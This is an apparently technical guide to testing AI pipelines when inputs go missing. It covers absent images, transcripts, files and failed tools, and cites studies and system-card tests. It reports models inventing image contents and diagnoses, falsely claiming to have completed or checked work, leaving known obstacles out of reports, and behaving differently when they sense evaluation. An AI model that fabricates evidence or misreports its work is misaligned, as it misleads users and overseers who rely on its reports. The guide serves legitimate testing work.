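Removing words was the only kind of damage that ever cut performance by more than half. A reader can often work out that "diabtes" means "diabetes", but not what a missing word was.

The abstract reports that performance was stable or better in 151 of 270 cases, which is more reassuring. That total combines all three kinds of damage. For removed words alone, performance was stable in 8 of 24 cases. The total also counts each classification result four times, for accuracy, precision, recall and F1, so the 270 cases are far from independent.

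The study is only indirect evidence about missing fields, because random deletion usually leaves fragments of every fact, whereas a failed upload removes a whole transcript and leaves the other fields intact. The results are also averages, which can stay the same when deletion makes some answers right and others wrong.

One of the corrected answers shows why an improvement needs checking. An abstract about gallbladder cancer had the official label "digestive system disease", but the model called it a neoplasm, meaning a tumour. When the damage affected words such as "cancer" and "carcinoma", the model gave the official label. Gallbladder cancer is both a tumour and a disease of the digestive system, so both labels were reasonable. The study counted the change as an improvement because its labelling scheme allowed only one label and the damage had hidden the evidence for the other.

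### A checklist with known rules

Scores that ordinary code calculates from fixed rules are easier to diagnose. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes AgentScore, which uses a language model to propose rules for medical checklists and to help choose among them. Code tests the rules on patient data, and the finished checklist gives one point for each rule a patient meets. No language model helps score the patients, so AgentScore is a comparison for the ticket scorer rather than evidence about how language models score.

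One checklist for predicting deaths among hospital patients with heart failure has six rules, and a patient with at least three points counts as high-risk. Suppose a patient meets four of the rules: a raised white-cell count, a raised white-cell count together with low bicarbonate, high blood urea nitrogen, and an emergency admission. If the white-cell count is missing and any rule that can't be evaluated counts as false, the patient's score falls from four to two and the patient is no longer classed as high-risk. This change can be calculated from the rules before running any tests with missing data.

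For a score that predicts death, this treatment of missing values errs toward underestimating risk, so the paper is wrong to call it conservative. A missing measurement can remove points from a simple rule but never add them, which means the patients with the least complete records will tend to look the safest.

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also dropped measurements at random in two tasks, predicting deaths in intensive care and predicting deaths among people with cystic fibrosis. They compared AgentScore with Optimal Checklists, an earlier method that chooses from a fixed set of items. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is equivalent to chance.

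| Task | Method | Nothing dropped | 10% dropped | 25% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | AgentScore | 0.738 | 0.717 | 0.688 |
| Intensive care | Optimal Checklists | 0.759 | 0.746 | 0.710 |
| Cystic fibrosis | AgentScore | 0.601 | 0.591 | 0.576 |
| Cystic fibrosis | Optimal Checklists | 0.454 | 0.461 | 0.466 |

Three of the four rows show a gradual decline. In the last, the checklist's score started below chance and rose towards chance as more data were missing, so the rise is not evidence of better performance. The changes in its score are also much smaller than the variation between its training runs.

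AUROC depends only on how the scores rank patients. If every patient's score fell by one point, AUROC wouldn't change, but everyone with exactly three points on the heart-failure checklist would drop out of the high-risk group. A hospital would also need to know how many decisions changed, which the paper doesn't report for this test.

Even the direction of the change is uncertain, because the description of the dropout test doesn't specify which of two methods for handling missing inputs applied. The method in one appendix is to treat a rule as false when its input is missing and can't be estimated reliably. The method in another is to fill the gap with an earlier or later reading, or with the median if there is none. Under the second method, a missing heart rate would add a point whenever the median is used and meets the rule, so the same gap could raise one patient's score and lower another's.

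## Testing missing images, files and tools

A pipeline can also lose a whole input. An image may fail to upload, a program may leave a file out of the request, or a search tool may be down when the model calls it. The rest of the prompt often still refers to the missing input. For example, a customer may write "see the screenshot" and the company's instructions may tell the model to examine it, even though the model never received one.

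### Four versions of one request

Suppose the company lets customers attach a screenshot to a ticket, and the scorer now also has to return the error message in it. One customer writes, "The export fails, see the screenshot." The screenshot shows the words "Bank authorisation expired", which appear nowhere else in the ticket. The tester sends this ticket in four versions:

| Version | Image | Line about attachments in the prompt | Correct error message |
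|---|---|---|---|
| Complete-input control | Attached | "Attachments: 1" | "Bank authorisation expired" |
| Silent absence | None | No line | null |
| False presence | None | "Attachments: 1" | null |
| Announced absence | None | "Attachment missing: upload failed" | null |

False presence imitates a fault in which code counts the attachments when the customer submits the ticket, but a later step loses the image. The tester leaves everything else unchanged, including the customer's mention of a screenshot. Unlike a text field, a removed image can leave behind a file name such as "bank-auth-expired.png", a thumbnail or an automatic caption that reveals what it showed, so the tester should check the finished request for these.

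Suppose the tester runs 100 such tickets and gets these results:

| Version | Supported message | Unsupported message | Null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete-input control | 95 | 3 | 2 |
| Silent absence | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| False presence | 0 | 85 | 15 |
| Announced absence | 0 | 15 | 85 |

The control shows that the scorer can read screenshots. Telling the scorer that the screenshot is missing cuts the number of invented messages from 70 to 15, so it is worth having ordinary code check for the attachment and write the notice. The remaining 15 need a different fix, because the scorer invented them despite the notice. A wrong attachment count raises the number of invented messages from 70 to 85.

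If the urgency score is the same in all four versions, the tester can change the input instead of deleting it, as with a text field. If a screenshot of a harmless warning gets the same urgency as a screenshot of a failed payroll across many tickets, the scorer probably doesn't use the image.

### Descriptions of images that never arrived

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested silent absence with 200 questions that need an image, ten in each of 20 categories. The subjects included medical scans, birds, circuit diagrams, paintings and handwriting. The researchers sent the questions without images and, in most cases, without other instructions. A few, such as one about the phase of the moon, could also be read as general questions, so the researchers added a sentence telling the model to answer from the image.

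A reply counted as a "mirage" if it described an image without expressing doubt or mentioning that there was none. The models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. These four models now have successors, so the figure may not hold for current ones. The newer models aren't necessarily safer, since some newer versions in this test had higher rates than older versions of the same model.

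The models often invented precise details. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate, "BYR 3342", and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with suitable anatomical detail. Someone who read only one of these replies would have no reason to suspect it was invented.

GPT-5 judged all the replies, flagging those that mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate was the percentage it did not flag. This makes the rate an imperfect measure of fabrication. It could miss a hedged fabrication such as "This may be melanoma" and could include a refusal on other grounds that doesn't mention the image. A tester can avoid both problems by recording separately whether each reply acknowledges the missing image and whether it describes specific content. Some replies do both,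 for example "No screenshot came through, but the error is an expired authorisation."

Instructions meant to keep a model close to the evidence made mirages more common. When Asadi and colleagues repeated the test with a prompt that ended "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data," most of the models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Prompts like this are common because they improve accuracy when there is an image. When there is no image, the instruction further implies that one exists.

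A line such as "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rates sharply. Without that line, the models noticed a missing image more often in the vendors' chat products than through the API, the interface that other software uses. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the chat products contain extra safeguards. Adding the line made the chat products do about as badly as the API. An engineer who tries a few tickets in a chat window may therefore see the model ask for the screenshot, and then deploy a pipeline in which it doesn't. The test has to use the production interface and prompt, including any attachment line that the code generates.

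### Invented diagnoses

To see what models describe when they invent a medical image, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a description and a final diagnosis of five types of image: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They sent the same request 200 times for each type. The request included the false attachment line, so it tested false presence, which is harder than plain silence.

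"Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but diseases taken together were much more common. The no-diagnosis group combined refusals, empty replies and replies pointing out that the image was missing. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A healthy person whose photograph failed to upload could therefore be referred to a surgeon.

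Asadi and colleagues conclude that the invented answers tend towards disease. This describes the replies accurately, but the cause is less certain. They tested one model with one wording, and asking for a "final diagnosis" may itself suggest that something is wrong. Asking whether the scan is normal might produce a different mix of answers.

Despite the bias, these errors can also be falsely reassuring. When asked to interpret a chest X-ray that didn't exist, GPT-5 wrote a structured report listing no acute abnormality. If the patient had a collapsed lung, that would be worse than a false alarm.

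Models invented answers much less often in a later study, described by Sapio (2026) in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*. Siddharth Vohra, a master's student at Carnegie Mellon University, asked Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini about chest X-rays, brain scans and skin images without supplying them, using 12 simulated patient profiles that varied in age, gender and race. Of about 11,700 responses, roughly 82% declined to answer because there was no image. The other 18%, or about 2,100 responses, gave a diagnosis.

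The drop from more than 60% to 18% doesn't show that models improved, because the two studies used different prompts and scoring. Asadi and colleagues counted every reply that neither noted the missing input nor expressed doubt, while Vohra counted invented diagnoses. Asadi and colleagues also included birds and license plates, where a model may be less careful than with a patient.

A tester can learn more from how the invented diagnoses varied with the patient. Claude named melanoma in nearly every response about a mole on a 65-year-old white man. In the chest X-ray questions, GPT-5 named sarcoidosis, a rare inflammatory disease, for about 77% of young Black patients. Sapio doesn't specify whether this is a share of all responses or only of the invented diagnoses. Either way, the models used the description of the patient in place of the missing image, and the overall rate of 18% doesn't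 show how much the risk depends on the patient.

This also means that comparing repeated runs will catch only some inventions. When models invent different tissues for the same missing slide, as in the Mirage examples, the disagreement between runs exposes the invention. But if every run reports melanoma because the patient is an older white man, the runs agree even though no image supports the diagnosis. A better check is to leave the image out and change the remaining fields. If the scorer reports "authorisation expired" for business accounts and "plan limit reached" for free ones, it is inferring the error from the account type.

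### Correct answers from invented evidence

Suppose a customer on the free plan writes that the export stops after 100 rows. The screenshot is missing, but the scorer describes a red banner and returns "plan limit reached", which happens to be the message in the real screenshot. An accuracy test would pass this output. But if the next customer on the free plan has an export that stops because of a corrupted file, and the scorer again makes up the contents of a missing screenshot, it will give a confident wrong answer.

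Asadi and colleagues measured how often models can succeed this way by running four models on six public benchmarks of questions about images and videos, first with the visual input and then without it. They divided the accuracy without the visual input by the accuracy with it, and called the result the mirage score. Each model's average score was between 70% and 80%. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top.

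The models' explanations for their choices often described features of the missing image and looked the same as explanations written with the image present. A model's stated reasoning therefore can't establish that it used the image.

The mirage score overstates how much the models could infer from text, because it includes lucky guesses. One benchmark, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 80% with the images would score 50% on average by guessing at random without them, and so keep 62.5% of its accuracy. The prompts also pushed the models to answer. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the models had to select exactly one option, and none of the options was for a missing image, so these results can't show whether a model would have abstained if it could.

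The published counts for three of the models allow a more detailed analysis. The MicroVQA benchmark covers microscope images, MedXpertQA-MM covers expert medical questions, and MMMU-Pro covers 30 academic subjects.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% |
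| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% |

According to the paper, MMMU-Pro has four options per question, so random guessing would score 25%. Subtracting 25 points from GPT-5.1's accuracies leaves 22.9 points without images and 51 with them. GPT-5.1 therefore keeps 45% of its above-chance score without images, compared with 63% of its raw score.

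The table also contradicts the claim by Asadi and colleagues that, in every pairing of model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. Images raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 36.7 points from 32.1% on MicroVQA, and by 39.9 points from 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM. The table's figures come from a later step of the study, which may have used separate runs. The main finding still holds, since models without images score well above chance, but Gemini 3 Pro gained a lot from the images.

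### A radiology model that takes no images

Asadi and colleagues removed every image from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, and trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model, on 100,000 of its questions. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, the model beat all the frontier image-reading models in the comparison, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that resembled those of a model with access to the X-ray.

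The small model was trained on 100,000 questions from this benchmark and could learn which answers tended to go with which wordings. A radiologist has no reason to know such patterns, so the comparison doesn't show that the model is better at radiology. The result does show that the questions contain enough clues to earn a high score without the X-rays, but the frontier models may not have relied on the same clues, because they didn't have the same training.

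The same weakness can affect a company's own test set. If staff write a summary after looking at each screenshot, and the summary stays in the ticket, a scorer can do well without any screenshots. Running the whole set once without the images will show whether this is happening.

Asadi and colleagues use that run as a filter, which they call B-Clean. They remove every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without its image, then compare the models on the rest. The filter left 240 of 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, accuracy with images fell to between 15.4% and 23.2%, about what guessing would give with five options per question.

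Those low figures partly reflect how the questions were selected. Removing each question that a model got right without the image leaves questions whose wording points towards a wrong answer, and it also discards good questions that a model happened to guess. Asadi and colleagues therefore warn against treating the cleaned accuracies as absolute measures, but they do use them to rank models. The ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, where GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places. The new gaps between them are small, about five questions on one benchmark and ten on the other.

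For a company's tickets, a less strict version is enough. The tester can run each ticket several times without its screenshot and set aside those that the scorer gets right every time. The tester can't use those tickets to check whether the scorer relies on screenshots, but they are still useful for testing over-abstention if the text actually contains the answer.

### Announcing that the image is missing

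Asadi and colleagues also compared removing images silently with telling the model they were missing, using GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. In the announced version, the prompt added that "the image has been removed for this question" and told the model to take its best guess and write down its reason. Accuracy was lower with the announcement on all three benchmarks. Of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, the model did better in 23 with the silent version and in five with the announced version, and two were tied. Such an uneven split would be very unlikely if the wording made no difference.

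Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in two ways, and they acknowledge that this is only an inference. When told to guess, the model reasons cautiously from the question, but when it behaves as if there were an image, it also picks up hidden patterns that help it choose the right option. This would explain the results, and it would mean that benchmark designers who look for weak questions by asking a model to guess will miss some of them.

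The comparison can't isolate the effect of the announcement, because the prompt changed in two ways at once. A test that could would need four versions:

| | No request to guess | Request to guess |
|---|---|---|
| **No notice** | The silent version | Not in the study |
| **Notice that the image is missing** | Not in the study | The announced version |

If accuracy also fell in the bottom-left version, which includes the notice but doesn't ask for a guess, the notice would be responsible. If accuracy fell only when the prompt asked for a guess, that request would be responsible. The ticket scorer's announced version belongs in the bottom-left cell, because a company that wants a null shouldn't ask for a guess.

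The comparison measured how often GPT-5.1 chose the right option, not how often it invented an image, so lower accuracy isn't a bad result here. A model that reports the missing picture every time and scores zero would rank below one that answers 48% of questions correctly while describing pictures it never received, but it is more useful to a hospital.

Kim and Jung's mathematics test and the coronary-care experiment both suggest that models handle missing information better when the prompt explains it. The notice about the missing screenshot should therefore include an instruction, for example "Attachment missing: upload failed. Return null for the error message." The tester can run the prompt with and without the second sentence of the notice.

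### Files that won't open and tools that don't answer

A missing document needs the same four versions as a missing image, plus some specific to files. The file may be listed but impossible to open. It may open but contain no text, as when a program tries to extract text from a scanned page. Or it may be the wrong customer's file, in which case the scorer has something to read and needs to detect the mismatch.

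When a pipeline uses tools, a failed search can look like one that found nothing. For example, if the scorer searches the company's records for earlier contacts and gets no results, the records may contain none, or the search may have failed.

| Fault to imitate | What the model receives | Accurate report |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is gone | Instructions that mention a search tool, and no such tool | "Could not search for earlier contacts." |
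| The call fails | An error or a timeout | "The search for earlier contacts failed." |
| The failure looks like a result | "0 results", although the customer rang three times | "The search returned no earlier contacts." |

In the last row, the model's input doesn't show that the search failed, so the fault is in the tool. The tester should fix the tool's error message before attributing the fault to the model. The control is the same ticket with a working search.

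OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test called Broken Search Tool. The model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a slightly updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed nearly three times as often as GPT-6 Luna.

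These ratios are good evidence of improvement, but a company can't use them alone to estimate how often the failure will occur, because a tenfold fall could be from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%. The test also measures only disclosure. A model would pass if it reported that the search failed and then invented three earlier contacts, but it would fail if it answered correctly from memory without mentioning the search. The ticket test should record whether the model reports the failed search and whether each claim is supported. It should also check that the report of the failure reaches a field that the receiving program reads.

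A companion test, Coding Deception, covers a wider range of misleading reports, including false claims that the model completed an action, checked its work or had access to a tool. GPT-5.6 Sol made such claims four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI picked the tasks to provoke this behaviour and warns that the rates won't match those in ordinary use. Broken Search Tool is also artificial, because the tool is down in every task.

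OpenAI ran both tests without the developer prompt that its own products include to discourage deception. Users of those products may therefore see fewer failures than OpenAI did in the tests. A company that calls the model through the API writes its own prompt, so its pipeline may be closer to the test conditions than OpenAI's products are.

A model may also recognise an obvious test and behave better than usual. In OpenAI's simulation of about 50,000 coding tasks from its own staff, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.83% of tasks, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures come from a different test, but a task that fails because its only tool is missing could easily look staged. Disabling the search on a few tickets in an ordinary batch would be more convincing.

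The same kind of simulation gives some evidence that the improvement extends beyond purpose-built tests. GPT-6 Sol was flagged for minor misbehaviour in 14.80% of the tasks, down from 19.67% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Deception and concealed uncertainty were among the categories that fell most.

### Blocker Deception and the GPT-6.2 models

Disclosure got worse again in the next release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a page on a test called Blocker Deception, where a blocker is an obstacle that stops the work. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the card found overall that the two new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

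A model that overlooks a missing file needs a clearer signal, such as an announcement in the prompt. If the model found that the file was missing but left this out of its report, a clearer signal may change little, and the company should look at how the prompt asks for the report. The tester can tell the two apart by checking the log of tool calls. If the log contains a failed attempt to open the file and the report doesn't mention it, the model has omitted a known obstacle. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can also ask the user a question in Codex and carry on with work that doesn't depend on the reply, so the tester should read any questions along with the final report before classifying a run.

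If the log shows such omissions, the company can add an instruction such as "List every file you could not open and every tool call that failed", then run the missing-file tickets with and without it.

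## Testing the whole pipeline, including crashes and recovery

The scorer passes its own test if it returns null for the payroll ticket, but the ticket can still end up at the back of the queue. The next program may turn the null into 0, or reject it and call the model again until the model returns a number. If the scorer makes up a sentiment, every later program treats it as data. A test of a single model call can't find these faults, so the tester also has to send the ticket through the real pipeline and see where it ends up.

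Spring AI's *Schema Validation & Self-Correction*, for example, describes a retry loop that checks each reply against the schema, adds an error such as "missing required field" to the prompt, and calls the model again, up to three times by default. Nous Research documents a similar tool with the input "John, age unknown". If the model gives no age, the tool prompts it again with a note that the field is required, so only a reply with an invented age can pass.

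Suppose the schema forbids null, and the scorer correctly returns null on 70% of attempts. A test of one call would show a fabrication rate of 30%. With three retries, the chance that all four replies are null is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the pipeline would store a fabricated value for 76% of the tickets. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the error message has no effect, though it probably makes fabrication more likely.

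The share of outputs that eventually pass can't show this. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, classified the failures in 3,997 attempts from a pipeline with this kind of loop, but did not check whether the content was correct. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) recommends limiting the number of retries and stopping when a reply repeats. For the ticket, a second null is a good reason to stop because it suggests that the value is missing.

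Invented values also become harder to spot as they move through a pipeline. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, chained four model calls that extracted figures from company filings, analysed them, wrote a report and reviewed it. They changed 346 figures after the first step. Without access to the filings, GPT-4o flagged 72.0% of the errors at that point but only 50.9% in the final report. By then, a wrong cost figure had become a growth rate and a sentence about "cost headwinds".

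Singh and Pawar also tested checking the figures in code. With no check, 60.7% of the errors survived, compared with 58.4% with a check at the end and 16.2% with checks after every step. They conclude that timing matters more than method, but the end check could only detect errors, while the earlier checks also passed corrections to the next step. The experiment supports correcting errors early, but can't show how much of the gain came from timing alone. The checks also had the correct figures to compare against. A call without a transcript has no known correct sentiment, so the ticket pipeline has to check whether the transcript is missing.

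### Following the missing transcript

The payroll ticket passes through five points, and each needs its own check.

| Point | What can go wrong | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The lookup fails, and the code writes an empty string with no explanation. | The record distinguishes "no call", "not ready" and "lookup failed". |
| Scoring | The model invents a sentiment. | Urgency and sentiment are null, and the reason mentions the transcript. |
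| Validation | The validator rejects null and asks again. | The log keeps every attempt, and the accepted reply contains no value that the input doesn't support. |
| Routing | The code turns null into 0. | The ticket is in the queue for human review. |
| Storage | The database loses the reason, or saves the update twice or not at all. | Reading the ticket back shows one update, with the nulls and the reason. |

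The tester needs to save the data at each stage of the pipeline, because the final result may not show where the fault began. *Scaffold, Fill, Verify* (2026) describes test software that does this so a run that finishes with empty data doesn't count as a success.

The routing fault can be as small as two words of Python:

```python
urgency = output["urgency"] or 0
queue = "alert" if urgency >= 7 else "routine"
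```

The "or 0" sends a null to the routine queue without an error. Without it, Python raises an exception when it compares null with 7. JavaScript treats null as 0 in this comparison, so the ticket silently goes to the routine queue. In SQL, the usual database language, a comparison with null is neither true nor false, so a ticket with a null urgency is missing from both the list of tickets at 7 or above and the list of those below 7.

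At the storage step, a tool can report success even when nothing has changed. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) blocked changes to airline reservations while the tool still reported success. The AI agent relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In a related comparison, removing a cue to read the reservation back raised the number of such runs from 76 of 115 to all 115. Reading the ticket back in ordinary code avoids depending on the model to do it.

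### A short fault-injection procedure

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see how a system responds. Removing a field from a record is a simple form of it. For a whole pipeline, the tester also makes services fail:

1. Run complete tickets with the injection software installed but switched off. This control shows whether the software itself changes the results.
2. Inject one fault at one point and keep everything else the same. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, did this by recording every tool response in a normal run, then replaying them with one changed.
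3. Confirm from the log that the fault occurred.
4. Repeat with a fault that clears after one call and one that persists. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes for each fault whether a retry can succeed: it can after a brief timeout, but not after the supplier suspends the account.
5. Record the outcome at each point in the pipeline, not only at the end.

The third step matters because a fault in a tool can't affect a run that never calls the tool. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, found that 55 of their 450 runs with fault injection switched on received no fault. Including those runs made the average drop in score look smaller, at 60% instead of 67%.

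Five faults make a reasonable first test of the ticket pipeline.

| Fault | How to cause it | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The transcript service doesn't answer. | The pipeline tries again, then refers the ticket to a person. |
| Empty response | The service reports success and returns no text. | The pipeline treats the call's content as unknown. |
| Partial record | The transcript stops halfway. | The output uses only what the first half supports and mentions the cut. |
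| Changed field name | "account_type" becomes "plan". | An engineer gets an alert, and the scorer reports its assumption. |
| Null where text is expected | The customer's message is null. | The scorer uses the transcript, or refers the ticket if there is none. |

For each fault, the tester answers four separate questions:

- **Detected:** did any part of the pipeline register the fault?
- **Reported:** did the news reach a person or program that could act on it?
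- **Contained:** did the pipeline keep unsupported values out of later steps and continue to process other tickets?
- **Recovered:** did it obtain the missing information and finish the ticket correctly?

One run of the five faults might give these results:

| Fault | What happened | Detected | Reported | Contained | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | A retry fetched the transcript. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
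| Empty response | The scorer wrote "no complaint on the call" and gave a 2. | No | No | No | No |
| Partial record | The scorer returned null and referred the ticket. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Changed field name | The scorer noted an assumption, which the next program discarded. | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Null message | The code crashed, alerted an engineer and left 40 tickets waiting. | Yes | Yes | No | No |

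A single pass mark would not show most of this. The partial record led to a good outcome without recovery because the pipeline gave the ticket to someone who could phone the customer.

Empty responses deserve extra attention. Mazumder and Lia tested five agent configurations on 12 types of fault, with ten scenarios for each. On average, the agents passed 8.6 of the ten timeout scenarios but 4.2 of the ten in which a tool returned nothing without an error. To pass the empty-response scenarios, an agent had to treat the result as missing information, not as evidence that nothing existed. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed nine of them, while Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 mini, both old models, passed one each.

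Adding retries raised Llama's score on timeouts from three to ten out of ten scenarios, but its score on empty responses rose only from one to two, which could easily be chance. A retry usually needs an error to trigger it, and an empty response doesn't produce one.

A pipeline can finish its run even though a fault has made its results worse. When Iannillo and colleagues injected faults into the tool calls of two open models, more than 90% of runs still finished, but the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

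### A controlled stop and an unhandled crash

Both a controlled stop and an unhandled crash leave the payroll ticket without a score, so counting missing scores can't distinguish them. In a controlled stop, the pipeline saves the ticket, records the reason, notifies someone and continues with the next ticket. An unhandled crash ends the program wherever the error occurs, so the ticket may be lost or only partly processed.

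*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes a usable test for a controlled stop, in which generated programs receive failed calls, empty results and null fields. A program passes if it detects the error, reports useful details and exits with an error code instead of an answer. The program doesn't have to avoid the failure, since that may be impossible.

A tester who uses Mazumder and Lia's labels needs to add a category for program crashes. Their label "safe abort" means that the agent stopped and explained why, and "crashed" means that its reply was incoherent or useless. Neither label covers a program that terminates unexpectedly, because it sends no reply to classify.

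Crashes are most troublesome when the pipeline has already acted. Suppose it submits the referral of the payroll ticket and crashes before the confirmation arrives. If it repeats the update after restarting, a second reviewer may get the same ticket, but if it skips the update and the first attempt failed, no reviewer gets the ticket.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested ways of handling crashes by interrupting updates at chosen points. The most complete version of the software gave each update a fixed key so that the database would ignore a second copy (idempotency), kept its own log of updates in progress, and checked the database after a crash to see whether the update had gone through.

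In 200 tests that crashed or repeated an update, each of three simpler versions duplicated the update 117 times, and the complete version never did. Switching off the check that runs after a crash caused no duplicates, but in all 100 cases where the crash came after the update, the software could not determine whether the update had happened and did not recover. Removing the log and its related safeguards cut successful recoveries from 300 out of 300 to 200.

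The protection slowed processing, and the complete version handled updates at about a seventh of the rate of the least protected one. Xu replayed stored model replies against a test database on one machine, so the results describe the software around a model and not any model's behaviour. For the ticket pipeline, the equivalent test is to kill the program just before it saves the referral and, in a separate run, just after, then restart it and check that there is exactly one referral each time.

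### The Evidence-State Reliability study

*Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) measured detection and recovery separately in a three-stage pipeline, with the model GLM-5.2 running every stage. The decision stage assessed a case, the audit stage looked for problems with the evidence, and the escalation stage tried to deal with them.

The 60 cases came from complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Rahman made four versions of the evidence for each: complete, compressed with details lost, missing some required elements, and mixed with conflicting information. This gave 60 × 4 × 3 = 720 calls, of which 713 produced results. Rahman excluded the other seven, which ended in timeouts or connection errors.

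Rahman recorded parser validity, which is whether software could read the output and find the required fields, and stage success, which also required a positive judgment of validity from the model. For the missing-evidence version, the results were:

| Stage | Readable, complete evidence | Successful, complete evidence | Readable, missing evidence | Successful, missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
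| Decision | 30 of 59 (51%) | 30 of 59 (51%) | 35 of 60 (58%) | 0 of 60 |
| Audit | 30 of 58 (52%) | 30 of 58 (52%) | 41 of 60 (68%) | 0 of 60 |
| Escalation | 25 of 60 (42%) | 25 of 60 (42%) | 32 of 60 (53%) | 0 of 60 |

The other two kinds of damage also reduced success to zero at every stage, so success fell in all nine comparisons, while parser validity rose by 7 to 37 percentage points. For missing evidence, the rises were 7, 16 and 12 points, and all three 95% intervals include zero, so chance could explain them. Rahman suggests that less evidence may leave the model with less to fit into the form, but didn't test this.

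Every readable audit flagged the damage, including all 41 for cases with missing evidence. The other 19 audits of cases with missing evidence were unreadable, so the pipeline received a usable warning in 68% of those 60 cases. Two of the 41 readable audits also carried a flag for false assurance. The escalation stage recovered none of the 32 readable cases with missing evidence and none of the 80 with other kinds of damage.

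### Whether an honest answer counts as a failure

Rahman's rule, like the scoring in MissDiag, can count an honest answer as a failure. This happens when the model gives a negative judgment because the evidence is insufficient, and says so. A model that invented the missing facts and called the result valid would have passed.

The counts suggest that the model may have responded correctly to damaged evidence. All 85 readable outputs based on complete evidence had a positive judgment, and none of the 385 based on damaged evidence did. If every negative judgment accurately reported a gap, the success rates for missing evidence would be 58%, 68% and 53%, higher than those for complete evidence. These are upper limits, because an output can contain both a negative judgment and an invented fact. Rahman didn't publish the prompts or raw replies, so outsiders can't check the replies or rule out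 that the prompts revealed the damage to the model.

The size of the fall in success is also misleading. Success with damaged evidence was always zero, so the fall equals the success rate with complete evidence. That rate was low only because about half of the outputs from complete evidence were unreadable. If all of them had been readable and judged valid, the fall would have been 100 percentage points instead of about 50, even with the same behaviour on damaged evidence.

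Rahman points to a second measure, how often the model marked the evidence as adequate. It fell by the same amount as the first measure in eight of the nine comparisons, and in the ninth the two drops differed by one case. This is weak confirmation, because both measures come from the model's own output and may measure nearly the same thing. Rahman acknowledges that independent people would have to check the judgments.

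Iannillo and colleagues found a similar problem in their scoring. One agent scored 0 on every measure after reporting that its map search was unavailable and offering to try another approach. Another scored 9.3 out of 10 for completing the task, even though it worked from memory and never called the unit-conversion tool it was supposed to test. The company avoids this problem by having a written rule for each missing field.

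### Whether recovery was possible

Rahman's recovery rate of zero is also hard to interpret because the missing-evidence version removed facts that the task required, and the study didn't test fetching more evidence, using another model or asking a person. If the escalation stage had no way to recover the facts, it could at best defer the case, and the study didn't measure how well it did that. A high recovery rate would have been more worrying, because the model would have had to invent the facts or report success without them.

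In an example from *MemDoctor* (2026), the experimenters removed a figure from an AI agent's stored notes, leaving only that a change had cut lead time "by a significant amount". When the model reviewed its own answer, it found nothing wrong, because the answer matched the notes. A separate check detected that the amount was missing from the notes, and the system restored it from the original conversation. The check could have detected the gap without that conversation, but the system needed it to recover the figure.

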